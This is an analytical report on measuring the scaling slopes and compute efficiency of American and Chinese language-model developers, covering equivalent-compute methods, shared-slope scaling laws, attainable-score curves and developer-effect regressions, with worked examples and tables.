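Choshen and colleagues also tested whether one family's curve could help predict another's. They took a and α from earlier work, estimated the other constants from a new family's smaller models, and predicted the loss of its largest model. For OLMo, an open American family, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter models with an error below 1%. For Meta's OPT family, the error in predicting the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters and fell to 15% when they started from 30 billion.

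Some of the scatter is due to chance, because two models trained with the same recipe from different random starting points can differ by up to about 4% in loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and training can never bring it below 1.9, the floor Gundlach and colleagues used. A 4% increase in loss raises the part above that floor from 1.10 to 1.22. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, undoing that increase would take about three times as much compute, so one model with an unusually high or low loss can noticeably change the curve fitted to its family. Choshen and colleagues call five models a safe number for a fit and advise training more sizes instead of repeating one size.

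The families they name include Pythia, Bloom, GPT-3 and Gopher, but none from a leading Chinese developer. Later experiments help explain why modern families can still scale similarly. Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" version without four improvements introduced since 2017, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. The improvements raised the curve's level but left its exponent, or slope, almost unchanged. Two labs that both use Transformers could therefore differ in many details and still have nearly parallel curves.

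### Fitting the sizes of an open family

An analyst with benchmark scores for several sizes of one open family can calculate each model's compute from 6ND, convert the scores to log-odds and fit a straight line. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a related method on 36 model sizes from 11 designs. It fitted an S-curve to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict the scores of models with up to ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for overall benchmark scores, and individual tasks were much less predictable.

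DeepSeek took four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained them further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results. If Alibaba trained every size on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to parameters, and an analyst can find the slope of the scaling curve without knowing that number. The last column below corrects for guessing, since GPQA Diamond offers four answers per question.

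| Parameters | AIME (maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | −2.02 |
| 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | −0.75 |
| 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | −0.18 |
| 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | −0.02 |

The fitted slope on GPQA Diamond is 1.6 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute (90% interval 0.9 to 2.3), or about 22 percentage points in raw score. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports 12 points across many developers' models. On MATH, the slope is only 0.9 log-odds.

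The GPQA slope also falls as the models grow, from 1.9 between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters to 0.4 between 14 and 32 billion. One likely reason is that R1, the source of the training examples, scored 71.5%, which left the largest model little more to learn from it. Another is that the number of tokens was fixed. If only N grows, the term b / D^β in the loss formula stays constant and adds to the floor, so the curve flattens sooner than it would if Alibaba increased the data along with the model.

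These four models are therefore a poor guide to Alibaba's own scaling slope. DeepSeek also built the two smaller ones from mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 and the two larger ones from general versions, so their starting models were not trained the same way either. The original Qwen2.5 models would give a cleaner test, though the fixed token count could still change the shape of the curve.

Even clean families might not be enough to detect a realistic difference between labs. Suppose each lab releases five models, evenly spaced over a hundredfold range of compute, and each model's index is typically off by 2 points. The standard error of each slope is then about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that of the difference between the slopes is about 1.8. If the slopes were 10 and 8, the 2-point difference would barely exceed its standard error. Spreading the models over a ten-thousandfold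 range would halve the error, but the four Qwen sizes cover only a 21-fold range.

### GPT-5, mini and nano

OpenAI sells GPT-5 in three sizes: the full model, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Unlike with the Qwen2.5 family, OpenAI has not published the parameter counts or training tokens of any of these models. If all three compute estimates were off by the same factor, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its slope. But the slope depends on the ratios between the models' compute, which are also unknown.

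The slope estimated from human preference votes depends on the assumed ratio of training compute between two models. Epoch AI reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time, which equals a gap of about 42 points on Arena's rating scale. Judging by speed, Epoch finds it plausible that OpenAI's mini models have several times fewer parameters than the full ones. The slope would be 88 rating points per tenfold increase in training compute if GPT-5 used 3 times as much as GPT-5 mini, and 42 points if it used 10 times as much.

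Knowing the compute would still not be enough to measure the slope, because OpenAI probably distilled the mini model from a larger one, training it on the larger model's outputs. Suppose two models trained separately would score 130 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 140 at 10²⁵ FLOP, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If distillation lifts the smaller model to 134, the apparent slope falls to 6. An analyst would then underestimate how much OpenAI gains from extra compute, because the small model also benefited from the large model's training run.

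The lift also varies by benchmark. Mini models often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts, so the same three models would give a steeper curve on those tests than on reasoning tests. Two points determine a straight line, so three models leave only one point to check the fit, and a single unusual model can change the slope without making the fit look clearly wrong.

### Innovations that save more compute at larger scale

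In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calls a method scale-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, in small training runs but helps increasingly in larger ones. Such a method makes a scaling curve steeper. If richer labs benefit most from these methods, the gap between American and Chinese labs could grow faster than expected from their compute alone.

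The main experimental evidence compares Transformers with LSTMs, the type of language model that preceded them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20–30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to cut the removable part of the loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to cut it to 2.5. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

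They attributed another factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, which corrected an earlier practice of making models too large for their data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is extrapolated a long way from tiny models, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs.

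A scale-dependent method steepens the curve of every lab that uses it. Chinese and American labs both switched from LSTMs to Transformers, so both groups' curves became steeper. A lab with more compute gains more only because it is further along the curve. For mixture-of-experts models, Ant's fit suggests that a lab with ten times as much compute as its rival gets an efficiency gain about 26% larger, which is small compared with the tenfold difference in compute.

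The labs' slopes would differ if only one of them had the method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers with little compute may miss such methods, because small experiments show little benefit. Epoch AI also argues that testing whether an algorithm scales takes a lot of compute, and notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. But it adds that scarce compute pushes labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and credits DeepSeek with a more efficient attention method and a new reinforcement learning algorithm. It concludes that new algorithms probably don't favour labs with less compute and might favour labs with more. It bases this conclusion on examples, and no measured slopes support it.

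Some improvements may help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han combined model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that the data gain would be smaller in large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large model can also learn from lower-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run would have to repeat many times.

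If that is right, a lab with unusually good data selection would have a curve that is higher at small scale but flatter. Patel and Han also argue that many model improvements mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it within the chips' memory. In an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP, those improvements would appear to save little compute. A lab could therefore lead another in small experiments but fall behind it when both trained their largest models.

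## Equivalent compute: comparing one family with another

Few labs have released enough models of known compute for outsiders to fit a separate scaling curve to each lab. Outsiders can instead fit one curve to a model family whose compute is public and compare every other model with it. A model's equivalent compute is the amount this reference family would need to match it. Dividing that amount by the compute the model actually used gives its compute efficiency. Ruan and colleagues developed this method for language models in 2024 and called it an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of new training runs.

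### From a table of scores to a measure of capability

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families. The families included Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma from the United States, and Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi and DeepSeek-Coder from China. The scores came from eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and languages other than English.

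They then reduced the eight scores to a few principal components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

Next, they estimated each model's training compute from 6ND wherever the developer had published both numbers, and compared it with the components. Within each family the relation was close to a straight line:

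S = θ_f log C + ν_f

S is the model's position on the three components, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and level of family f. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that used a consistent recipe (R² above 0.9). The other two components were noisier.

The equation allows families to differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. It assumes the components mean the same thing in every family, so two models with the same S should do equally well on a new task, whoever trained them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to the 47 smallest models and predicting how the 30 largest would do on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. The components gave much better predictions than training compute did. In a separate test on agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker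 models alone. That result supports a shared capability scale for closed and open models, but it doesn't show how efficiently GPT-4 uses compute, because their data doesn't include its compute.

### The equivalent-compute formula

To predict the share y of a task that a model will solve, Ruan and colleagues combine its components into one number, P:

ln(y / (1 − y)) ≈ P = β · S + α

The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. Within one family, S is linear in log C, so P must be too:

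P = w log C + b

An analyst fits w and b to the models of the reference family. For any other model, the analyst calculates P from its benchmark scores, puts it into the same equation and solves for the compute:

log C̄ = (P − b) / w

C̄ is the equivalent compute. Calculating it does not require knowing the model's own compute, so it can be done for a closed model. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as the reference, so their results are in "Llama 2 FLOP".

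The weights β depend on the task, so one model can have a different equivalent compute for arithmetic than for agent work. Any capability index that rises linearly with log C can replace P. For current models, an index such as the ECI is a better choice because the leading models get nearly everything right on most of the eight benchmarks from 2024.

Suppose the reference family gains 0.8 log-odds from each tenfold increase in compute. A closed model scores 1.2 log-odds above the level that the reference family reaches at 10²⁴ FLOP. The reference family would need 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 tenfold increases to catch up:

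C̄ = 10²⁴ × 10^1.5 = 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With the same benchmark scores, the closed model would be 3.2 times as efficient as the reference family if its true compute was 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about a third as efficient if it was 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How errors carry through

Writing e for efficiency, the calculation is

log e = (P − b) / w − log C

An error in the compute estimate, C, therefore changes the calculated efficiency by the same factor, so an estimate ten times too low makes the efficiency ten times too high. Errors in the other inputs usually have a smaller effect. In the example, an error of 0.2 log-odds in P, about 5 percentage points on a task the model solves half the time, changes the efficiency by a factor of 1.8. A reference slope of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would raise the equivalent compute to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a slope of 0.9 would lower it to 2.2 × 10²⁵. The effect of a slope error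 grows with the model's distance from the reference family.

Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute "Speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The same uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the model's efficiency, and the factor-of-1.8 error from the benchmark scores adds little to it. Disclosing a closed model's training compute would therefore remove most of the uncertainty about its efficiency, while more or better benchmarks would remove little.

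Even an upper limit on a model's compute is useful, because it gives a lower limit on the model's efficiency. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of those models had an equivalent compute of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be more than 3.2 times as efficient as the reference family.

For two models A and B, subtracting one efficiency from the other on the log scale gives

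log(e_A / e_B) = (P_A − P_B) / w − log(C_A / C_B)

The reference family's level b cancels out, so it does not matter whether the family was good or bad for its time. Its slope w still matters unless the two models are equally capable. In that case, the ratio of their efficiencies is the inverse of the ratio of their compute, and the comparison does not need a reference family.

### GPT-4 and an early DeepSeek model

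The data that Ruan and colleagues published include GPT-4, a closed American flagship, and DeepSeek LLM 67B, an open Chinese model released several months later. Both are post-trained, so the chat version of Llama 2 is the natural reference. Its smallest and largest sizes differ by exactly a factor of ten in compute, so the slope per tenfold increase is the difference between their scores in log-odds. This is 0.93 on MMLU, after correcting for guessing, and 1.21 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks.

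| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek LLM 67B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵, estimated | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU score | 86.4% | 71.7% |
| Equivalent compute by MMLU | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Efficiency by MMLU (Llama 2 = 1) | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval score | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Equivalent compute by HumanEval | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency by HumanEval (Llama 2 = 1) | 6.7 | 23 |

On these figures, DeepSeek's model was 2.2 times as efficient as GPT-4 by MMLU and 3.4 times as efficient by HumanEval. But the compute figure for GPT-4 is Epoch AI's "Likely" estimate, which could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 22 by MMLU and from 0.3 to 34 by HumanEval. The scores show that GPT-4 was the more capable model, but its compute is too uncertain to tell which lab trained more efficiently.

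The slope adds further uncertainty. On MMLU, the base versions of Llama 2 have a slope of 1.49 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, which is steeper than the slope of the chat versions. With the base slope, DeepSeek's advantage would be 5.5-fold instead of 2.2-fold. Both models are also well beyond the range of the reference family, whose best MMLU score is 63%.

### The choice of benchmark

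Open models remove most of the uncertainty about compute and make it easier to see how much the result depends on the benchmark. The next table applies the formula to four base models from the same data, with the base version of Llama 2 as the reference. Microsoft trained Phi-2, a small model, partly on text written by another model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency by MMLU | By HellaSwag | By HumanEval |
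|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 6.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-72B (Alibaba) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 2.3 × 10²² | 14 | 2 | 220 |

Yi-34B was about eight times as efficient as Llama 3 70B when measured by MMLU and about five times as efficient when measured by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. There was almost no difference on HumanEval. An analyst could therefore report a large Chinese advantage or almost none from the same two models, depending on the benchmark.

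Part of the gap on MMLU and HellaSwag comes from Meta's deliberate choice to train Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, five times as many as Yi-34B. Training a smaller model for longer takes more compute than training a larger one to the same level, but the smaller model takes less compute to run. Measuring by training compute makes that choice look inefficient. Some models' training data may also have included benchmark questions, which Ruan and colleagues say their method does not account for.

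Phi-2's figures are too high for a different reason. Ruan and colleagues call the Phi family an outlier and attribute this mainly to the compute used to generate its training text, which 6ND leaves out.

The comparison comes out differently again for factual recall. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses a similar ratio for model size, dividing the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model by the number that model has. On reasoning benchmarks this ratio has doubled about every 3.5 months, which would compound to more than a hundredfold over two years. On obscure facts, however, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found almost no gain over time at a fixed size. A lab's models can therefore be far ahead of an older reference family in reasoning but need about as many parameters to store the same facts.

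Averaging many benchmarks gives a steadier figure but makes it harder to see how the choice of benchmarks determines the result. For example, newer models would look less efficient in an index with many factual questions than in one made up mostly of mathematics.

### The choice of reference family

Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and log compute separately for three generations of Meta's models. On their scale, each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41 points for the first LLaMA family, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. They found no clear explanation for why Llama 3.1's slope was lower.

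The difference in slope matters when converting a score gap into compute. GPT-4.5 scored 0.32 points above GPT-4o on this scale, which corresponds to 5 times as much compute using Llama 2's slope and 14 times as much using Llama 3.1's. Each family had only four models. Ho and colleagues used the average slope for their main result and assumed that it applies to every lab at every scale. They also left out distilled models.

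One remedy is to train the reference family specifically for comparison. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes models that share an architecture, tokenizer, training recipe and evaluation method but differ in their training text. The best one, trained on a trillion tokens of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ collection, performed about as well as the published model SmolLM2-1.7B with much less compute. Such controlled runs also help show when another family's curve is steep only because its small model is weak.

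A reference family can come from any country, but it should cover the same range of compute as the models being compared. Llama 2's largest model used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Using the Llama 2 family to measure current models means extending its trend line far beyond the data, and those models have often had kinds of post-training that Llama 2 did not.

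### A shared slope with a separate level for each family

Ruan and colleagues give each family its own slope and its own level, so placing a family on its own curve takes at least two sizes, and more to check the fit. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, a scaling law for what they call skills, reduce this to one. They assume that every family gains the same amount of skill from extra parameters and data, and that families differ only in a constant. For skill k in family i,

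skill = α_ik + β_k0 log N + β_k1 log D + β_k2 log N log D

The three β coefficients are the same for all families. The constant α_ik is the family's efficiency at that skill, and it includes the effects of everything the model does not measure, including data quality and post-training. The model predicts benchmark scores by passing weighted sums of the skills through an S-curve.

Parameters and tokens enter separately because two models with the same estimated training compute (6ND) can have different strengths. In a fit to 12 benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues found three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of tokens. Knowledge depended strongly on both. Instruction following rose sharply with post-training.

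Their data cover 30 families, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Yi-1.5. To test the model, they gave it data on only the smallest member of a family and used it to predict the scores of the larger ones. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included laws based on compute alone. They then repeated the test with the two smallest members, which provided enough data to fit an alternative law with a separate slope for each family. The results were much the same, so separate slopes brought no clear benefit.

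That is modest evidence that families scale in parallel, because a slope fitted to two models is very noisy. A law with separate slopes could therefore predict poorly even if the families' slopes differed. Maia Polo and colleagues tried a version in which the families shared α as well. On some benchmarks it predicted about as well as the full model, which suggests that most of the difference between families on those tests came from size and data.

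With a shared slope, one model from each lab is enough to compare the labs' efficiency, provided both models' parameter and training token counts are public. These counts are public for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it is unclear whether N should be its active or total parameter count.

A closed flagship does not meet the condition. Benchmark scores measure its skills, but the equation still has three unknowns, α, N and D. A high score could come from an efficient recipe or a very large training run, and adding more benchmarks cannot distinguish the two. If the same company has released an open model, as Google has with Gemma, an analyst could estimate α from that model and use it to estimate the flagship's compute. This requires assuming that the company uses equally good methods for both.

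Because all families share the same coefficients, the model also cannot show that one family gains more than another from each tenfold increase in compute. If American labs did gain more than Chinese labs, part of the difference would appear as a higher α and the rest as error. The interaction term lets the slope change with scale, but only in the same way for every family.

### The best score that a given amount of compute allows

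*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best models reach at each amount of pre-training compute, whereas the two previous methods describe a typical relation between compute and capability. The team used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, and evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models released up to March 2026.

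Their curve is an S-shape in log compute:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β log C))

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fit uses quantile regression with a target of 98%, so 98% of models should fall below the curve at every level of compute. The method weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it.

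The best score at each level of compute depends on luck and on the number of models tested, so Zhang and colleagues did not simply use that score. Models built to do well on the benchmarks can also raise it. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted curves give these attainable scores:

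| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore improved the prediction, but the remaining error is about as large as the 2% of models that are meant to fall above the curve. The check also covers only how often models beat the curve, not by how much.

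The curve is less precise than readers might expect from thousands of models, because most of them are adaptations of a much smaller number of base models, and all adaptations of one base have the same pre-training compute. Across the four periods, 633 of the leaderboard models were versions of Llama 3 8B. The shape of the curve depends mainly on just 26 bases that appear at least ten times in any one period, including Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models and American ones from Meta, Google and Microsoft.

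On four of the six benchmarks, the curve stayed nearly the same from one period to the next, with errors within 2 percentage points. Attainable scores kept rising on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The periods mostly covered less than a year of leaderboard releases, and over a longer time the curve moved even on a "stable" benchmark. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% at the start of the data to 52% at the end on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. The curve is therefore safest for comparing models released within a few months of each other.

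### Placing an American flagship on the attainable-score curve

When a Chinese model's compute is published, an analyst can use the curve to judge how well the developer used it. A score above the curve would put the model among roughly the best 2% for its compute. The analyst can also start from the model's score and use the curve to find how much compute the best open developers would have needed to match it. This is another form of equivalent compute, but it compares the model with the best models from many families instead of with one family.

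Closed models again need a compute estimate. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to leading models, many of them closed, using only those with a listed compute figure. For closed models, these figures are mostly outside estimates. If a figure was itself inferred from benchmark scores, relating that model's score to its compute would be partly circular. The attainable score on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest it showed no upward trend.

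Equivalent compute has no useful value when scores do not rise with compute. The formula divides by the slope, w, so when w is close to zero, a small difference in score becomes an enormous difference in compute. Developers have also made some of their largest recent gains in mathematics through post-training, which pre-training compute does not include. A lab with better reinforcement learning could score far above the curve on mathematics without having trained its base model more efficiently.

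Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced single benchmarks with principal components. Three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. This favours comparing models on one general index. A difference between labs on the other components, such as a strength in coding, could not be converted into FLOP.

They also checked whether models had trained on the 2025 AIME questions by comparing AIME scores with scores on an older mathematics test for 90 models. Models released after the contest did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The analysis pooled all developers, so it could not show whether Chinese and American models differed in this respect.

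A single curve gives every developer the same slope and level, so differences between labs appear only as distances from the curve. If American models were further above the curve at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴, while Chinese models' distance from it stayed the same, that would be evidence of a steeper American slope. Testing this would require several American models with known compute at both scales.

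Kearns also points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, which is a problem for any curve fitted to released models. A lab that trains five models and releases only the best will look more efficient by final-run compute than a lab with equally good methods that releases all five.

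## Developer effects: how much of the difference is compute

A regression can be fitted with the same slope for every developer but a separate level for each. That level, after adjusting for compute and release date, is the developer effect. Mertens and colleagues at MIT estimated it for ten American and Chinese developers, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier, and that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

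### The regression and its results

The measure of capability is a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and converted to log-odds. For model i, from developer j in period t, the equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here β is the slope. The period effect δ_t captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The developer effect ν_j captures what one company does consistently better or worse than others, and ε_i is the residual for each model. The first period ends in September 2023, the second runs from then to June 2024, and the third runs from July 2024 to March 2025.

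Most of the models come from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. The team calculated their compute as 6ND and used outside estimates for the closed models it added. The leaderboard models include 770 built on 211 base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The regression leaves the other 47% unexplained. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Among the ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. The developer's share ranges from 14% to 34%, depending on the sample.

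The slope and the estimate of shared progress also change with the sample. The last column below shows how many times more compute a model from the first period would have needed to match a model from the last period.

| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | Unexplained variation | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 (0.19) | 47% | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 (0.14) | 36% | 2.2-fold |
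| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 (0.24) | 32% | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 (0.12) | 39% | 51-fold |

The main estimate of shared progress is 7.5-fold, but it could be anywhere from 2-fold to 51-fold, depending on which models are included in the regression. The timing is also odd, because the middle period has almost the same effect as the last (0.70 and 0.69). This would mean that shared methods improved a great deal by early 2024 and then not at all.

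A 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 1.6 years between the middles of the first and last periods is about 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues, using the average slope of Meta's model families, estimated 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The two results are compatible, mainly because the second estimate's range is so wide.

### From a developer effect to a compute factor

A developer effect is measured in log-odds. To express it in compute, suppose that a better recipe works like multiplying the compute by a factor M. Then

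β log(M × C) = β log C + ν

Subtracting β log C from both sides leaves β log M = ν, so

M = 10^(ν / β)

OpenAI's effect in the full sample is 0.805 and the slope is 0.789. Dividing the effect by the slope gives 1.02, so M is 10^1.02, or 10.5. OpenAI's models therefore scored as well as small developers' models would have with 10.5 times the compute.

The next table applies the formula to the published effects. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the comparison group is evidently Nvidia. The effects imply that each of the other nine developers was more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, which must mean that Nvidia's few large models in the sample did very badly. Only the differences among the other nine are informative, so the last column compares them with DeepSeek.

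| Developer | Effect, all models (standard error) | Factor (small developers = 1) | Effect, large models (standard error) | Factor (DeepSeek = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 2.43 (0.20) | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7.0 | 2.08 (0.08) | 0.17 |
| 01.AI (China) | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 | 2.32 (0.21) | 0.57 |
| Meta (US) | 0.54 (0.28) | 4.8 | 2.03 (0.18) | 0.14 |
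| Google (US) | 0.63 (0.20) | 6.2 | 2.45 (0.22) | 1.1 |
| Anthropic (US) | 0.74 (0.66) | 8.7 | 2.61 (0.33) | 2.4 |
| OpenAI (US) | 0.81 (0.69) | 10.5 | 2.73 (0.35) | 4.2 |
| xAI (US) | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 2.83 (0.28) | 7.0 |
| Microsoft (US) | 1.41 (0.09) | 61 | 2.49 (0.10) | 1.3 |
| Nvidia (US) | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | Comparison group | – |

DeepSeek has the lowest factor of the ten developers in the full sample. Among large models, it is roughly even with Google, behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta.

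### Which differences survive the errors

The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about three times those for most other developers, because these three trained much larger models than the small developers they are compared with. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 times as much compute as a typical small developer and scores 3.2 log-odds higher. With a slope of 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, compute accounts for 2.4 of that, and the remaining 0.8 corresponds to a developer factor of 11. The factor would be 1.8 if the slope were one standard error steeper, and about 230 if it were one standard error flatter.

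Comparing two developers also requires knowing how the errors in their estimates are correlated, which Mertens and colleagues do not report. Without that correlation, we know only that the standard error of the difference is between the gap between the two standard errors and their sum. For OpenAI and DeepSeek among large models, the difference is 0.29 and its standard error is between 0.15 and 0.55. OpenAI's 4.2-fold advantage is therefore between about half a standard error and two standard errors from zero.

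Only two of the 36 pairs among the nine developers differ by more than two standard errors in every case. xAI is ahead of Qwen by a factor of 40, and Microsoft is ahead of Qwen by a factor of 7. In the full sample, Microsoft and Nvidia are clearly ahead of DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Meta, and 01.AI is clearly ahead of DeepSeek.

Even these results are less certain than they look, because the published standard errors leave out the luck of a developer that happened to release a few unusually good models. Mertens and colleagues clustered the errors by developer, but a regression with a separate effect for each developer forces that developer's residuals to sum to zero. The standard errors therefore reflect only uncertainty about the slope and the period effects.

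That luck can be large. Within the major developers, after adjusting for period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, one model typically differs from its developer's average by a factor of 4.3, and the average of four models typically differs from it by a factor of about 2. OpenAI's measured lead over DeepSeek is no larger than the typical difference between one model and its own developer's average.

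### Is there a national pattern?

In the full sample, the geometric mean is 14.5 for the American factors and 7.1 for the three Chinese factors. Microsoft and Nvidia account for most of the gap, and without them the American mean falls to 8.2. The differences within each country are much larger, since 01.AI's factor is ten times DeepSeek's and Microsoft's is nearly thirteen times Meta's.

Among large models, the six American developers are on average 3.3 times as efficient as the three Chinese ones. That gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, based on how much developers from the same country differ. Microsoft and Meta, whose models in the sample have published sizes, are on average slightly less efficient than the three Chinese companies. The American advantage appears once the closed developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are included, and most of their compute figures are guesses by outsiders.

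An error in the compute listed for DeepSeek-V3 could matter as much as any of this. Mertens and colleagues list the model at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND if N is its total of 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion of those are active, and using the active count gives 10^24.5 FLOP. The listed figure is 18 times too high, which makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was.

If the same error affected all of DeepSeek's large models, correcting it would raise the company's effect by about 0.59, with the slope held fixed. DeepSeek would then be about four times as efficient as OpenAI instead of a quarter as efficient. But the outside guesses for OpenAI's models may also use total parameters, and correcting those would shift the comparison back toward OpenAI. The study therefore gives no reliable ranking of the two companies and no sign of a general American or Chinese advantage in efficiency.

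It also cannot show whether either country's curve is steeper, because Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate separate slopes.

### Invention or distillation

A developer effect includes everything that raises a company's scores without appearing in its 6ND compute estimate. Examples are a better training recipe and distillation, since the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

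The two companies with the largest factors both relied on distillation. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly from its Phi series. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) states that the earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of GPT-4. It also reports that Phi-4 substantially surpassed GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions, so distillation cannot account for all of Microsoft's effect.

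Nvidia's case is easier to quantify. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro. In January 2023 it was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. They attribute the reduction about equally to shared progress and to differences between the developers.

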